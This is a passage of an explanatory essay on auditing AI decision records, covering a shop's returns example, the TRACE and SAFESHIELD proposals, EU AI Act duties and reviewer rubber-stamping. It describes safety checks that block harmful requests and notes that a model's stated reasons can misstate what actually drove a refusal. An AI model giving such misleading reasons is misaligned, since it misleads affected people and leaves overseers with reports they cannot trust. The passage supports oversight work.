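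Code can check that the quoted words appear in the customer's message, which is a simple protection against invented evidence. But a real quotation can still mislead if it leaves out context. Suppose she wrote that the battery "barely lasts an hour when I film at full brightness", and only "barely lasts an hour" was quoted. The quotation would pass the check, but the condition would be missing. An auditor therefore needs the full message. The customer should be able to see her own record and nobody else's.

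With this record, the auditor can settle some questions mechanically, but not all of them.

| Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the code apply the limits correctly? | Rerun it on the stored inputs |
| Was version 7 in force that day? | Check the version history |
| Did the customer write the quoted words? | Search her message |
| Would the model answer "faulty" again? | Rerun node B, if the provider still offers that version |
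| Is the battery faulty? | Have a technician test it |
| Is a battery that lasts an hour "faulty" under the policy? | Judgement |
| Is a 30-day limit fair? | Judgement |

If the auditor reruns node B and gets "faulty" again, that still says nothing about the battery.

Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, make a similar distinction. They have language models carry out small tasks within established methods of analysis, such as risk management. Their "Explainability Barrier" separates the model's own reasoning, which stays hidden, from the method's formal steps, which are open to inspection.

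One structured reasoning method scores each option against weighted criteria. Suppose a shop weights customer satisfaction at 0.6 and cost at 0.4, and the model scores each option out of 10 on both.

| Option | Satisfaction | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 8 | 4 | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 |
| Store credit | 5 | 7 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8 |

An auditor can confirm both totals exactly. But if the model had given the refund a 6 for satisfaction instead of an 8, the refund's total would have been 5.2 and store credit would have won. Nothing above the barrier shows why the model chose 8. Jansen and Pehlke's claim that their approach turns opaque inference into auditable decision traces is true of the arithmetic, but the inference is as opaque as before. They hope to lower the barrier by formalising more of the steps, as the shop does when it has code compare one hour with ten.

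### TRACE and SAFESHIELD

Two proposals from 2026 specify such records in detail. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) defines a standard record for the claims that an AI agent relies on. It includes the claim and its type, the evidence, the objections, any tests the claim failed, any missing information, and a verdict of accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject. The main rule is that the system may not make a lasting change, such as saving a memory or approving a plan, without a record.

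In their main example, four people are waiting at an apartment building to be rescued from a flood, and the planner wants to send a boat through a short northern channel.

1. A prediction service gives the plan a success score of 0.92. But the same service reports that the situation is unlike those it can predict reliably (0.82 on a measure of unfamiliarity, and only 0.28 on a measure of support).
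2. The claim that the channel is passable fails a fixed test on those values. The verdict is "defer", and the record lists what is missing, a current observation of the channel.
3. A second record clears a drone to go and look.
4. The drone finds debris. The system adds a revised record that rejects the northern route, and keeps the original.
5. Another record supports a longer southern route, and the boat goes that way, with the approval of a human commander where the rules require it.

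The shop could use the same pattern at node B. If the customer's message doesn't make clear whether the item is faulty, the shop would record the decision as on hold and ask for a photo or video, instead of treating silence as "not faulty".

Chang and Chang also say that any program that acts on a record must reject versions it can't read, treat an incomplete record as a reason not to act, and write its own decision back into the record. A favourable verdict is only advice, so a program that handles more serious matters can require more evidence or pass the case to a person.

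The flood numbers are invented and the paper reports no experiments, but it states in advance what would count against the design. In one planned test, two otherwise identical agents would work through several weeks of tasks, and only one would have to justify its memories with records. If that agent did no better, the records would have added no benefit. Chang and Chang also acknowledge a limit that no such test would remove: "Gates verify field consistency, not field truth." If the shop's agent falsely ticks the box for "customer did not drop it", the record will still pass.

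*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a working system for a narrower purpose, safety checks around a small language model. The system makes four decisions about each request: whether to admit it, how to handle it, whether there is evidence to support an answer, and whether to release the answer. For each decision, whether it lets something through or blocks it, a Decision Trace stores the stage responsible, the rule or threshold, the evidence, the outcome, and details such as the time.

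In one sample record, the system blocks a request for bomb-making instructions in 0 milliseconds and names the rule that was triggered. In another, it lets through a question about the capital of France. The rule field is blank, but the record shows that the moderator marked the request safe and that the system classed it as a general question and released the answer. If a harmful request got through, an investigator could use a record like this to see that the moderator had wrongly marked it safe.

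The most useful experiment for accountability compares enforcing a decision with only recording it. Zhou and colleagues ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests through two versions of the system. In the first, a rejection at the admission stage ended the process. In the second, the system recorded the rejection and carried on. The first version stopped 81.5% of the harmful requests and the second stopped only 54%, although the record of the admission decision was equally good in both.

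| | TRACE | SAFESHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| What one entry covers | A claim that would justify an action | One of four safety decisions about a request |
| Stored basis | Evidence, objections, failed tests, missing information | Rule or threshold, and evidence |
| Corrections | New revisions, with the old ones kept | Not specified |
| What was tested | Nothing yet | The safety checks and the links between them |
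| Tested with human auditors | No | No |

SAFESHIELD handled 498 of 600 test scenarios correctly. Zhou and colleagues say that the traces of the other 102 can be used to find the stage where each failure first became visible. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often an auditor would find the right stage, or how long it would take.

Neither design has a field for who must answer for a decision or how to appeal it. In SAFESHIELD, "responsibility" means a stage of the software, such as the input check. Zhou and colleagues write that their traces do not by themselves establish accountability and are meant to support human and institutional oversight.

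### What the EU AI Act asks

Zhou and colleagues cite the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, as one reason to keep such records. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. An ordinary returns procedure is unlikely to count as one, but a system that used a model to assess the creditworthiness of customers who wanted to pay the shop in instalments generally would.

| Provision | What it asks | Would a trace be enough? |
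|---|---|---|
| Article 12, logging | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | A controller's log of inputs, steps and outcomes probably could be. The model's written reasoning could not, because it may leave out what the system did |
| Article 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it | No. A trace can help them understand a case, but the shop must provide people with the training and authority to act |
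| Article 86, explanation of individual decisions | A person significantly affected can get a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Partly. The facts, rules and path supply most of the content, but someone may have to put them into plain words |

The model's stated reasons are a risky basis for the explanation in the last row. If the model cited a refused applicant's short employment history when her postcode had led to the refusal, the explanation would be clear but would mislead her about what to contest.

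The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A shop that accepts appeals for a year should keep its logs longer.

These logging and oversight duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, moved the start dates for high-risk systems. Under that law, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

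### Do tidy records lead to rubber-stamping?

A human reviewer is supposed to catch what the code and the model got wrong. But a file with a rule, a quotation and a neat conclusion may look so thorough that the reviewer approves it without checking.

In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models state their answer first and then defend it in fixed sections, as lawyers often do. On yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance, average accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 78.6% for chain of thought and 80.9% for an answer without any explanation. They warn that structured justifications may make wrong answers more convincing. They also say that the clear format makes it easier for reviewers to find errors in the reasoning, but they tested neither claim on people.

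Qian and colleagues' results show that good form is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. Six measures of form, such as whether the conclusion has its own heading or the text uses the field's technical terms, were all higher on average for correct answers. But their correlations with correctness were between 0.20 and 0.42, so each measure accounts for at most 18% of the variation in correctness. The researchers note that a response can score well on these measures and still contain factual errors.

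The evidence that records make errors findable is better, but it comes from researchers who were looking for errors. Schabert and Peters found the badly ordered escalation rule and the broken barcode tool in their step records, and Gao and colleagues traced the missed advertising violation to one node. An employee who has to approve 200 cases in a morning may not search the records for errors.

To check whether a reviewer is catching errors, the shop could plant 50 altered records among the real ones, for example with "not faulty" in place of "faulty", and count how many the reviewer catches. The approval rate can't show this, because if 95% of the decisions that reach the reviewer are right, someone who approves everything without reading will also be right 95% of the time. The shop could also give half of its reviewers the model's reasons and the other half only the customer's message and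 the policy. If the first group caught 20 altered records and the second 35, seeing the reasons would be making reviewers miss errors, and the shop should show them only after the reviewer has reached a decision.

This test misses the cases where the model answers "not faulty", because a person sees them only if the customer appeals, and many won't. The shop could send a random sample of these cases to a technician. If 5% of the store-credit decisions were wrong, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong decision.
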